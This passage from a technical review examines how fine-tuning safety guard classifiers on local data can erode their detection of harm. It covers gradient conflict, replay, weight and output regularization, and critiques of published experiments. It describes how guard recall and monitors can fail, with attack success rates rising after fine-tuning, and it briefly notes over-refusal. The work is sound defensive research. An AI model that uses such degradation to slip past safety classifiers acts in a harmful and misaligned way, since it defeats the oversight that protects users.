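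Counting blocked messages is a poor substitute for comparing the new guard with the old one. Sandoval and Topcu point out that harmful text the guard misses looks like ordinary passed traffic and doesn't change the count. They built a better monitor, which reads the guard's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. It raised an alarm in all 100 of their main simulated runs, but the median alarm came only once an incoming item had an 11.5% chance of belonging to the new harm category. Few real categories of harm would make up that much of a service's traffic. If requests for help with fraud were one message in a thousand, a guard that had stopped catching them could go undetected by such a monitor for a long time. Comparing the two guards would reveal those messages among the first disagreements, provided the old guard used to catch them.

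## What research on continual learning predicts

Training on a few hundred local examples can change a guard's verdicts on texts that look nothing like them, because every verdict comes from the same weights. Researchers have studied this interference in neural networks since at least 1989. Their account predicts which datasets should do the most damage and how much old data is needed to prevent it. Most of their experiments used image classifiers or chat models, so these predictions still need testing on guards.

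### Conflicting gradients

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Let g_old be the gradient on the old examples and g_new the gradient on the new ones. A plain training step moves the weights by −η × g_new, where η is the step size. If the step is small, its effect on the old examples is about

change in old loss ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

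The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, training on the new data also improves the old verdicts, but if it is negative, the gradients conflict and the loss on the old data rises. For example, the old data might include harmless questions about killing frozen programs, which push down a weight that responds to "kill". If the local data use the word only in threats, they push the same weight up, and each training step on them makes the guard a little more likely to flag the programming questions.

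How much training on a second dataset interferes with the first depends on how far their answers disagree. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) tested this in a toy network of adjustable resistors, varying the second task from a copy of the first to its exact reverse. As the tasks diverged, their gradients became more opposed and the network forgot more of the first task. Adding a new language with unchanged rules should be near the harmless end. A policy that reverses old verdicts is nearer the other end, and training on it may also damage verdicts that were meant to stay the same, such as those on other drugs when only the cannabis rule has changed.

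In language models, *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) computed the product for each weight separately. It was negative for 50% to 75% of the weights, and these negative products outweighed the rest, so the overall dot product was negative too.

### How much old data offsets the conflict

Replay adds old examples to the new training data. If the old examples carry a share r of the training weight, the combined gradient is r × g_old + (1 − r) × g_new, and the old loss changes by about

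−η × [r × |g_old|² + (1 − r) × (g_old · g_new)]

Assume that both gradients have the same length and that the cosine of the angle between them is c. The bracket is then proportional to r + (1 − r) × c, which is zero when

r = −c / (1 − c)

With a cosine of −0.3, r is 0.3 / 1.3, so the old data must carry about 23% of the weight to stop the old loss from rising. With a cosine of −0.01, 1% is enough.

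The cosine of −0.3 is only an illustration, and real conflicts may be much milder. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* that mixing in as little as 1% of the original pretraining data kept language models from forgetting that data. Their models learned to predict the next word in specialised text, a task that may conflict less with earlier training than learning new safety labels would.

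The replay share also depends on the relative lengths of the old and new gradients. In a classifier, an example's gradient is roughly proportional to its error. An unsafe old text with a score of 0.95 has an error of 0.05, while an unsafe local text with a score of 0.30 has an error of 0.70. If the old gradient is a fourteenth as long as the new one, the same derivation gives a replay share of 81%. But at this point each step barely changes the old loss. As the guard gets worse on the old texts, their gradients grow and the replayed examples have more effect on each update. A small share of replay may therefore limit the damage without preventing all of it.

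The share of training data can also differ from the share of training weight. *Forget About It* (2025) describes a model trained on law questions with some mathematics replayed. When mathematics made up 1% of the input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), it made up about 11% of the tokens the model learned to produce, because the law answers were short. When it made up 10% of the input tokens, it made up 56% of the tokens the model learned to produce. For a guard that outputs a single label, the share of examples is a better measure of training weight than the share of input tokens.

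### What the first-order account leaves out

The dot product treats the loss as a straight slope. Adding the curvature gives

change in old loss ≈ g_old · Δ + ½ × Δᵀ H Δ

Here Δ is the total change in the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that long training leaves the old gradient close to zero, so the curvature term dominates. New data could then cause forgetting even if their gradient did not initially conflict with the old one.

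*A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) seems to conflict with this result. Its experiments trained three families of models on a sequence of text classification tasks, and the first-order term accounted for most of the large increases in loss on earlier tasks. Both results can be right, because the gradient of the old loss is near zero only at the start of training on a new task. After a few steps, the weights have moved away from the minimum and the first-order term matters again.

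Common optimisers such as Adam also combine each new gradient with earlier ones. *A Step Towards Forgetting* shows that the accumulated gradients can reduce performance on an old task even when the current gradient protects it.

In the same experiments, the total probability of the old answers fell in every run, although the models usually got better at telling those answers apart. Such a fall could lower Llama Guard's score, which is the raw probability of "unsafe", but not Shieldstral's, which depends only on the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no". The effect should be smaller when localization keeps the same labels.

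g_old is also an average over all the old examples, so it can agree with the new gradient even when the gradient for fraud strongly conflicts with the new one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato avoid this by storing some examples from each old task and computing a separate gradient for each task. If the new gradient conflicts with any of these, their method replaces it with the closest gradient that conflicts with none. On the rotated digits, backward transfer after five passes was −0.02, compared with −0.40 for the plain network. A team could treat each harm category as a task, but the method depends on the stored examples representing the category well, which is doubtful for the rarest harms.

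Finally, the size of a rise in loss doesn't determine whether the verdict changes. If an unsafe text's score falls from 0.95 to 0.80, its loss rises about twice as much as when a score falls from 0.52 to 0.48, but only the second fall produces a negative flip.

### Too many unsafe examples, or too few

The proportion of unsafe texts in the local data can shift old verdicts even if every label is correct. Suppose half of a guard's original training texts were unsafe, and a team fine-tunes it on local data that are 80% unsafe. Suppose also that the local texts are as easy to classify as the old ones and that only the guard's bias adapts, meaning the constant it adds to every raw score. By Bayes' rule, the best new bias multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by

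(0.8 / 0.2) / (0.5 / 0.5) = 4

An old text with a score of 0.30 has odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 4 gives 1.71, which corresponds to a score of 1.71 / 2.71, or about 0.63. The guard used to pass this text but now blocks it, along with everything else it used to score above 0.20.

Mostly safe data have the opposite effect and reduce recall. If 20% of the local texts are unsafe, the guard flags only texts it used to score above 0.80. With 6% unsafe, as in Foo and Khoo's Singaporean data, the cutoff rises to 0.94, and an unsafe text that used to score 0.90 now scores 0.36. Text from ordinary forums is mostly safe, while a collection of attacks is mostly unsafe, so whether the guard flags too much or too little may depend on where the team found its data.

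Fine-tuning changes much more than the bias, so these figures don't predict its total effect. The team can easily correct the change in bias by moving the threshold or by weighting the training examples to keep the original balance.

### The local language as a sign of harm

A guard can also learn to treat a text's language as evidence of whether it is safe. If 80% of the Singlish texts in the training mix are unsafe, compared with 50% of the replayed English texts, then language predicts the label, and the guard can lower its loss by multiplying the odds of "unsafe" by 4 whenever it detects Singlish. The predicted probability that a harmless Singlish message is unsafe would rise from 0.30 to 0.63, while the probability for its English translation would stay at 0.30.

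English replay does not prevent the guard from learning to treat the local language as a sign of harm. It may make this shortcut easier to learn, because training on both languages lets the guard learn to tell them apart. The frozen English test would show no loss, but the guard would wrongly flag harmless local text, and perhaps text in related languages that a multilingual guard used to judge correctly. If most of the local examples were safe, the guard could instead learn to treat the local language as a sign of safety and miss harms in it.

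The way a team collects its data can create a similar shortcut. If the unsafe examples are machine translations and the safe ones come from local forums, the classifier can learn to treat stiff, translated phrasing as a sign of harm. Both shortcuts are predictions based on how classifiers learn, and how much they affect real guards would need to be measured. As a precaution, a team can keep the share of unsafe texts similar across languages and sources, preferably within each topic.

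### Replay, elastic weight consolidation and distillation

Replay minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

L = (1 − r) × L_new + r × L_old

Replay is the most direct remedy, and the developers of BabelGuard, a guard model, use it. The evidence from chat models is encouraging. *InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned models on new facts while replaying assistant turns, with one replayed sequence for every new one. Averaged over six settings, no general benchmark score fell by more than 3 points. Standard fine-tuning lowered scores by at least 28 points on every benchmark that required written answers.

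But a small amount of replay can fail under heavier training. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested models trained repeatedly on the same reasoning solutions. Replay prevented forgetting during gentle further training, but in one harsh stress test the model still lost 39.6 points, compared with 72.9 without replay. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model too small for both the old and the new data will forget something even with replay, which may matter for the smallest guard models.

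Elastic weight consolidation protects the weights that mattered most for the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, defined its loss as

L = L_new + Σ (λ / 2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ*_i)²

The sum runs over all the weights. θ*_i is the value of weight i after the old training, θ_i is its current value, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. F_i is the Fisher information, roughly the average squared gradient for that weight, which near a minimum approximates the curvature of the old loss. The penalty grows faster for important weights. If F_i is 100 times larger for one weight than for another, moving the first weight the same distance from its old value adds 100 times as much to the penalty.

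Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with its pixels shuffled in a different way. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved those tasks fairly well but left the network too little freedom to learn the next one. Scaling each weight's penalty by its Fisher information let the network retain the earlier tasks and still learn new ones.

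The method needs no old examples during fine-tuning, but it needs old data beforehand to estimate F_i. If that data contains almost no fraud, the weights that detect fraud may look unimportant. The formula also ignores interactions between weights. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated-digit test, the method's backward transfer after five passes was −0.11, better than plain training but worse than their own method. Other researchers have since tried Fisher-weighted penalties on guards.

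Distillation protects the old outputs instead of the old weights. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, ran the original image classifier on the new images before training and recorded its probabilities for the old tasks. They then trained on

L = L_new + λ × L_distil, where L_distil = −Σ q_old × log q_new

The sum covers the possible labels, and q_old and q_new are the old and new models' probabilities after softening, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, the value Li and Hoiem used, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25.

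Li and Hoiem's method needs no old data, which suits a team that downloads a guard without its training set. They acknowledge that the new inputs may represent the old ones poorly. For example, distillation on Singlish insults does little to preserve how the guard classifies English fraud. Li and Hoiem also gave the old and new tasks separate outputs, while a guard usually has one safe/unsafe output for everything. If the old guard labels text containing the slur "ceca" as safe, distillation on that text pushes the new guard away from the correct label.

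A better plan for a guard is to distil on texts whose verdicts should stay the same. The old guard supplies the labels, so no human labelling is needed. *Forgetting in Language Models* tested a similar method, which penalizes the difference between the old and new models' predicted probabilities, measured by KL divergence. Applying the penalty to old data kept the model's predictions on that data nearly fixed while it learned the new data. When the old data were unavailable, text that the model generated itself worked equally well. A guard that writes only labels would probably need another model to generate the text.

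Combining replay with a KL penalty also helps with LoRA, which does not prevent forgetting on its own. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), replaying a stand-in for the original training data cut forgetting to about a third, and adding a weak KL penalty cut it to less than a seventh, with no loss on the new task. A penalty ten times as strong almost eliminated forgetting but made the new task slightly harder to learn. Teams can also average the old and new weights after training.

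### Recent tests on chat models

Recent experiments have compared ways to choose training data. They measure whether chat models keep their abilities or still refuse harmful requests, but none measures a safety classifier's recall or false positive rate.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time: following instructions, general knowledge, or an arithmetic puzzle. They then measured the average drop on the other tasks, a mathematics test and two safety datasets. The supervised answers came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The results for the two larger models, in percentage points, were:

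| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
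| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the model generates during training. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning changed little in most settings, and a simpler algorithm caused about as little forgetting. Supervised training on correct answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting, but forgetting was mild or absent when the model generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data. In a simplified simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

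This advantage may largely disappear for a guard that outputs one of two labels. If the reward is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the wrong one, the average reinforcement update for an example equals the supervised update multiplied by the probability the guard gives to the correct label. If the guard gives a local slur only a 0.05 probability of being unsafe, the update would be a twentieth of the usual size. The method would preserve old verdicts partly because it learns the most important local examples very slowly. Guards that write out their reasoning are more like chat models and may benefit more.

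Another approach removes training examples that would damage the model. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, computed the length of each example's gradient and trained only on the 20% closest to the median length. They fine-tuned three chat models on four harmless datasets, one after another, and measured how often the models answered 520 harmful requests unsafely.

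| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random 20% | Elastic weight consolidation | Medium gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 17.4% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 40.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 14.1% | 6.0% |

The figures are averages across the stages of training and vary widely, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points for the Llama model even under the new method. The ranking of the methods is still fairly consistent. A KL penalty hardly helped, with rates of 33.5%, 43.6% and 17.8%. A likely reason is that Bach and colleagues used no safety data, so the penalty would have kept the models' outputs steady only on harmless tasks.

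Using this filter for a guard looks like a bad idea. In an audit of one dataset, the examples with the largest gradients were mostly tasks such as classification, whose short answers clashed with the chat models' wordy style. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples with medium gradients. A guard's answers are all short, so its largest gradients would come mainly from texts it misclassifies, including the local slurs and scams that the team wants it to learn.

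Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which safety examples are most useful to add. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples, and scored the harmfulness of its replies from 0 to 4. Without safety examples, the score was 2.37. Adding 150 random ones reduced it to 1.48, and spreading the 150 evenly across harm categories reduced it to 1.32. When the even sample contained only refusals of harmful requests, the score was 1.19. With 1,000 examples, the random and selected sets scored nearly the same, at 0.57 and 0.53. The abstract reports a 41% reduction from 0.05% more data, but the matching result used 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

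Sampling evenly across harm categories should help guards too, because a small random replay set could miss a rare category. Choosing only refusals is harder to transfer, because the nearest equivalent would be to replay only unsafe texts, which would distort the label balance. Similarly, when Pham and colleagues added more safety data, the model refused more harmless requests. A guard's replay set should therefore also contain safe texts, including some that resemble unsafe ones.

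A guard's developer could also prepare for localization before releasing the model. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained chat models for good behaviour across all the nearby versions that later fine-tuning might produce. For small changes, their objective is approximately

average reward − √(2 × ρ × variance of the reward)

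where ρ is the largest KL divergence from the original model that they want to guard against. Their models kept more of their safety behaviour after ordinary fine-tuning. The method needs control of the original training, so it is of little use to a team that starts from a finished guard.

When they fine-tuned ordinary safety-trained models on mathematics, safety scores fell as the KL divergence from the original model grew, and larger models lost less. Such a team could get a simple warning sign by computing the same divergence between the old and new guards' scores on unlabelled English text. It would be a rough indicator at best, because Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, and a guard's average drift can stay small while its performance on one category drops sharply.

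## Experiments with one round of fine-tuning

Few researchers have fine-tuned a working guard once and then tested it on anything other than the new data. No published experiment appears to report a guard's recall in its original harm categories before and after a single localization. Existing studies measure related things, such as how often the guard refuses to answer, how it scores on other public tests, or how a general model trained on one policy handles another.

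In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guards on harmless data and concluded that one had completely lost its safety behaviour.

### Three guards trained on harmless instructions

The three guards were IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 (2 billion parameters), Llama Guard 3 (8 billion), and WildGuard, which is built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Hossain and colleagues trained each one on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with written answers. They used LoRA with an inner dimension of 8 and went through the data three times, for about 190 weight updates. They wanted to imitate organisations that adapt an AI agent to medicine or law and then adapt its guard on similar harmless text.

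They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and sorted the outputs by keyword. An output counted as a refusal if it explicitly declined, as compliance if it provided harmful content, and as ambiguous otherwise. The last column of the table shows the results of the same training with a protective method that Hossain and colleagues propose.

| Guard | Output | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with protection |
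|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Refusal | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| | Ambiguous | 15% | 100% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Refusal | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| | Ambiguous | 90% | 75% | 65% |
| WildGuard | Refusal | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| | Ambiguous | 65% | 90% | 80% |

The team also compared the guards' activations, the numbers that each layer computes for a prompt. In the original Granite Guardian, the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts were 12.19 units apart. After fine-tuning, the distance was 0.00. Hossain and colleagues explain this with a "specialization hypothesis" that a guard stores the difference between harmful and harmless text in a few directions of its activations, so training that disturbs those directions does more damage than it would in a chat model. Granite Guardian's refusals fell by 85 points, compared with about 55 points for chat models in earlier research.

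### What the refusal test measured

Alpaca contains no safety labels. A team localizing a guard trains it on local texts with "safe" or "unsafe" as the answer, in the format the guard already uses. Fine-tuning on Alpaca instead trains the guard to write recipes and summaries, so the experiment shows what happens when someone retrains a classifier as a chatbot.

The keyword test has a related problem, because it looks for refusals and a guard that works properly doesn't refuse requests. Llama Guard answers "unsafe" and gives a category code. Before any fine-tuning, the test counted one refusal in 20 prompts and 18 ambiguous outputs for Llama Guard 3, probably because the keyword search missed its verdicts. Taken literally, the results would mean that a widely used guard had almost no safety behaviour to lose and that training on Alpaca tripled it. Inan and colleagues had warned that the first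 Llama Guard might produce unsafe text when prompted as a chat model, because nobody had trained it to chat safely.

Granite Guardian's result is harder to dismiss, because its refusals fell from 17 to none, far more than chance would explain. But it didn't comply with any of the prompts either. Hossain and colleagues describe its outputs as incoherent and off-topic, and read them as a sign that the boundary between harmful and harmless text had collapsed. A broken output format could produce the same kind of output. Either failure would make the guard useless, but a team would notice the incoherent output on the first day of testing.

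The activation figures may also reflect a numerical error. After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian scored 0.00 on four measures, including the distance between the two averages and the similarity to its original activations. The formulas give exactly these values if every activation is zero. About 190 small updates on harmless text would not normally make a model produce the same activations for every prompt. This is an inference from the published numbers. Repeating the run with another random seed would be an easy way to check it, but Hossain and colleagues report no repeat runs.

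WildGuard's fall from seven refusals to one is borderline significant. The paired test gives a p-value of 0.031 if the remaining refusal was on one of the seven prompts it originally refused, and 0.07 if it was on a different prompt.

Hossain and colleagues recommend tracking a guard's activations during fine-tuning as an early warning, but their own results give this little support. One of their preferred measures is CKA, which compares how two models arrange the same prompts and equals 1 when the arrangements match. After fine-tuning, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard both had a CKA of 0.83, yet Llama Guard 3 refused more often and WildGuard less often. Another preferred measure, the gap between activations on harmful and harmless prompts relative to their spread, rose slightly in WildGuard even though its refusals nearly disappeared.

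### WildGuard's attack success rate

A larger test used harmful prompts from four public collections. WildGuard's attack success rate, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning. It rose on all four, most on AdvBench (from 14% to 27%) and least on HarmBench (from 6.2% to 9.4%). The percentages are consistent with 36 successful attacks out of 392 prompts before fine-tuning and 67 after. Even if no prompt succeeded both times, the least favourable case, the p-value would be about 0.003, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

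It is less clear what an attack on a classifier achieves. An attack on a chatbot succeeds when the chatbot writes a harmful reply, and Llama Guard 3 probably judged WildGuard's outputs in the same way. If so, the test shows that a guard trained on Alpaca becomes more likely to answer harmful requests, which it would never have to do in deployment. Hossain and colleagues don't report how many of the 392 prompts WildGuard labelled as harmful before and after fine-tuning, which is the figure that matters for a guard.

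The rate also depends on a single judge. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of chat models after harmless multilingual fine-tuning, checked its guard's judgments against human labels, three other judges and human readers who didn't know which model had written each answer. It also tested whether the guard reacted to fine-tuned answers to harmless prompts. Hossain and colleagues did not run this control, and their behavioural tests contained no harmless prompts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on any safety benchmark.

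The text of *When Safety Geometry Collapses* puts the number of categories that got worse at 14 out of 22. Its table shows 11 that got worse, two that improved and nine that stayed the same. The rates in the table are all multiples of 6.25% or 10%, so each category had 16 or 10 prompts. Converted to counts, they match the published totals for three of the collections exactly (AdvBench has no categories). These are some of the categories with the largest changes, and physical harm:

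| Category | Prompts | Successes, original | Successes, fine-tuned | Successes, with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware and hacking | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Illegal goods and services | 16 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Hate, harassment and discrimination | 16 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sexual and adult content | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Violence | 16 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Fraud and deception | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Physical harm | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

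No category changed by more than three prompts, so none of the changes is significant on its own. Successful attacks in hate, harassment and discrimination rose from zero to three, which ties for the largest increase. This doesn't fit what Hossain and colleagues suggest, that fine-tuning did little harm in categories where WildGuard had started with no successful attacks.

### Fisher-weighted safety subspace regularization

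The protective method, Fisher-weighted safety subspace regularization, adds a penalty to the training loss. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to important weights, whereas this method penalizes changes to the activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts. It works as follows:

1. Run the original guard on 80 probe prompts, half of them harmful, and record the activations at the last word fragment of each prompt in several layers.
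2. In each layer, subtract the harmful average from the harmful activations and the harmless average from the harmless ones. Stack the results together with 32 copies of the difference between the two averages, multiplied by 5 so that it stands out.
3. Use singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and keep the top 32. These directions form the "safety subspace", which stays fixed from then on.
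4. During fine-tuning, run the probe prompts through both the original guard and the current one, and measure how far the activations have moved along each of the 32 directions.
5. Weight each movement, square it, and add the total to the loss.

The loss is

L = L_task + λ × Σ ‖F ⊙ U(h_new − h_old)‖²

The penalty sums over the layers and averages over the probe prompts. h_old and h_new are the original and current activations, U extracts their components in the safety subspace, and ⊙ multiplies each component by its weight from F.

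F is the average squared activation along each direction, rescaled so that the weights average 1. Despite the method's name, this differs from the Fisher information in elastic weight consolidation, which comes from squared gradients. A direction with large activations therefore gets a high weight even if the verdict doesn't depend on it.

The penalty's strength λ starts at 0.1 and adapts during training. Every 20 steps, the method compares the gradients of the task and the penalty, raising λ if they conflict and lowering it if they agree. Each adjustment changes λ by at most 2.5%. If a step means one weight update, there were only nine adjustments and λ stayed between about 0.08 and 0.125, so adapting it can hardly have mattered in this experiment.

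The subspace is also broader than its name suggests. Only 58 of the 80 probe prompts are distinct, 38 harmful and 20 harmless. After each class's average is subtracted, 58 prompts can vary in at most 56 directions, and the difference between the averages adds one more. Keeping 32 of these 57 directions preserves a lot of ordinary variation between prompts, along with the one direction that separates the two classes. The method is therefore close to distillation on a small set of old examples, applied to the activations instead of the outputs. An obvious alternative would be to replay the same 58 prompts with their correct verdicts, but the published results compare the method only with unprotected fine-tuning.

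Against that baseline, it did well on two of the three guards. Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts, compared with 17 originally and none after plain fine-tuning. WildGuard refused four, compared with seven originally and one after plain fine-tuning. Llama Guard 3 originally refused one prompt and now refused five, a larger change than plain fine-tuning had caused. WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, or 14 of 392 prompts, well below the original guard's 36.

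Hossain and colleagues credit the low attack rate to a sharper boundary between harmful and harmless activations. But they tested no harmless prompts, so the guard could equally have become more likely to flag any prompt. They also report no score on the new task. A team would need that score before using the method, because a penalty strong enough to stop the guard learning anything would also do very well on these tests.

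The protected WildGuard had one new failure, a 10% attack success rate on physical harm, where both the original and the plainly fine-tuned versions had 0%. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of physical harm prompts in the probe set and recommend choosing probe prompts from every category. The advice is sensible, but the 10% rate reflects one prompt out of ten, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45%. The probe set also already contained prompts about improvised weapons and poisoning.

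### Training on one image policy and testing on five

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of changing policies. The team tested image guards on one set of images under five written policies. The loosest, L1, treats every test image as safe. The strictest, L5, forbids even a picture of a kiss and makes 59% of the images unsafe. To build the test, the team edited unsafe images to remove only the violation, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The safe and unsafe versions look almost the same, so a model can't rely on the general scene.

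Piao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that reads images and text. They trained it on one policy at a time, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and tested it on all five. The paper describes training on every level, but its table covers only L1, L4 and L5. The changes from the untrained model, in points, were:

| Training policy and method | Change on that policy | Average change on the other four | Largest drop |
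|---|---|---|---|
| L1, supervised | +52.5 | −49.8 | −70.9 |
| L1, reinforcement | +2.5 | −1.7 | −4.7 |
| L4, supervised | +2.8 | +0.2 | −11.9 |
| L4, reinforcement | +4.3 | −0.3 | −4.2 |
| L5, supervised | +14.0 | −0.6 | −6.8 |
| L5, reinforcement | +2.5 | −1.5 | −5.1 |

The scores are F1, except on L1, where there are no unsafe images to find and the score is accuracy.

The supervised model in the first row learned to answer "safe" to everything because every L1 training label was "safe". It therefore scored 100% on L1 and had an F1 of zero everywhere else. This is the most extreme form of the label-balance problem, and a real local policy would rarely produce it. Reinforcement learning avoided this collapse but learned very little of the policy, raising accuracy on L1 only from 47.5% to 50.0%.

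On the other two policies, reinforcement learning had no clear advantage on average. Supervised training on L5 gained far more on L5 than reinforcement learning did, and it lost slightly less elsewhere. Reinforcement learning had smaller worst-case drops. The accuracy figures are consistent with a test set of about 118 images, so many of these differences amount to only a few images.

A second comparison is more favourable to reinforcement learning. QwenGuard-7B is an image guard trained by supervised fine-tuning on the LlavaGuard dataset. Piao and colleagues trained their own model on the same data with reinforcement learning.

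| Test | Untrained Qwen model | QwenGuard, supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, the training policy | 57.1 | 84.6 | 71.8 |
| UnsafeBench, another safety test | 41.7 | 43.6 | 62.4 |
| The five-policy test, average | 48.7 | 32.8 | 45.6 |
| General image questions, average | 56.9 | 36.0 | 57.0 |

QwenGuard learned its own policy best but lost 16 points on the five-policy test. Reinforcement learning produced about half as much gain on the trained policy and lost only 3 points on the test, though it still scored below the model without safety training. When Piao and colleagues added edited pairs of safe and unsafe images to the training data, the five-policy average rose to 49.4, slightly above the model without safety training. A text guard could use similar pairs. To train a guard on Chinese financial rules, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinGuard*, paired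 "How to fabricate financial statements" with "How to identify fabricated financial statements".

Part of QwenGuard's loss on general questions comes from answering in the wrong format. When asked to count the incoming cars in a picture and reply with one letter, it wrote a safety report instead. In the report it wrote that there were no incoming cars, so it had apparently processed the picture but no longer followed the instruction. The reverse may have happened to Granite Guardian, where training on ordinary answers seems to have displaced the verdicts.

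Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve a model's ability to recognize harm. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) trained general models on three sets of policies, then tested whether they could tell harmful replies from harmless ones. In one setting, accuracy dropped substantially after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The paper's training method was the most consistent across the three settings.

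### Llama Guard after a change of policy

A useful before-and-after comparison of an actual guard appears in a table made for another purpose. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, built a guard for finance, medicine and law and compared it with older ones, including Llama Guard and Nvidia's Aegis-Guard. Nvidia had made Aegis-Guard by fine-tuning Llama Guard with LoRA on a broader policy, so those rows show the same guard before and after adaptation. Aegis-Guard comes in a Defensive version, which treats borderline text as unsafe, and a Permissive one, which treats it as safe. Their F1 scores on prompts were:

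| Test | Llama Guard | Aegis-Guard, Defensive | Aegis-Guard, Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 61.6 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.8 | 67.5 | 74.7 |
| XSTest | 82.5 | 77.7 | 80.3 |
| HarmBench | 67.2 | 77.7 | 70.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 75.3 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 56.0 | 78.5 | 71.5 |
| Average | 69.7 | 75.5 | 75.1 |

The Defensive version's average rose by 5.8 points, while its scores fell by 8.3 on OpenAI's data and 4.8 on XSTest. The Permissive version gained almost as much on average and lost only 1.1 and 2.2 points on the same two tests. This suggests that the Defensive version's losses came mostly from its stricter treatment of borderline text rather than from forgetting, though F1 scores alone can't confirm this.

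### Llama Guard 3 in Taiwan

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) give the clearest example of a single localization of a guard in *TWGuard*. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 with LoRA on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts, about 7% of them unsafe, and tested it on 665 others. Recall rose from 56.4% (75 of 133 unsafe prompts) to 94.0% (125 of 133), and the false positive rate fell from 2.6% (14 false alarms) to 0.2% (one). About 69% of the prompts the original guard missed used a gossip-style format common on Taiwanese forums, in which a casual question carries an insult or a harmful request.

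Chu and colleagues based their labels on Llama Guard's existing categories, so they could easily have reused an old test set. But they checked retention only on ToxicChat, where the localized guard had an F1 of 64.5%. They compared this with 53.8% for the original guard, which they took from Qwen's report on Qwen3Guard instead of measuring it themselves. Choi and colleagues measured 53.7% for the same guard, so the baseline looks sound.

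The 11-point gain on ToxicChat, a dataset in another language, is good evidence that the localization didn't cause a general collapse like Granite Guardian's. But ToxicChat resembles the new training data. Both consist largely of informal messages from real users, and Chu and colleagues modelled their labelling process on ToxicChat's. They suggest this similarity as a reason for the gain.

In one of their additional experiments, training on a smaller set that was half unsafe gave a recall of 96.2% and a false positive rate of 0.9%. With 7% unsafe, both were lower, at 94.0% and 0.2%. Mostly safe training data should make a guard flag less, but the difference here was only three more missed prompts and four fewer false alarms, and the two training sets also differed in size. The same shift could also lower recall on English text.

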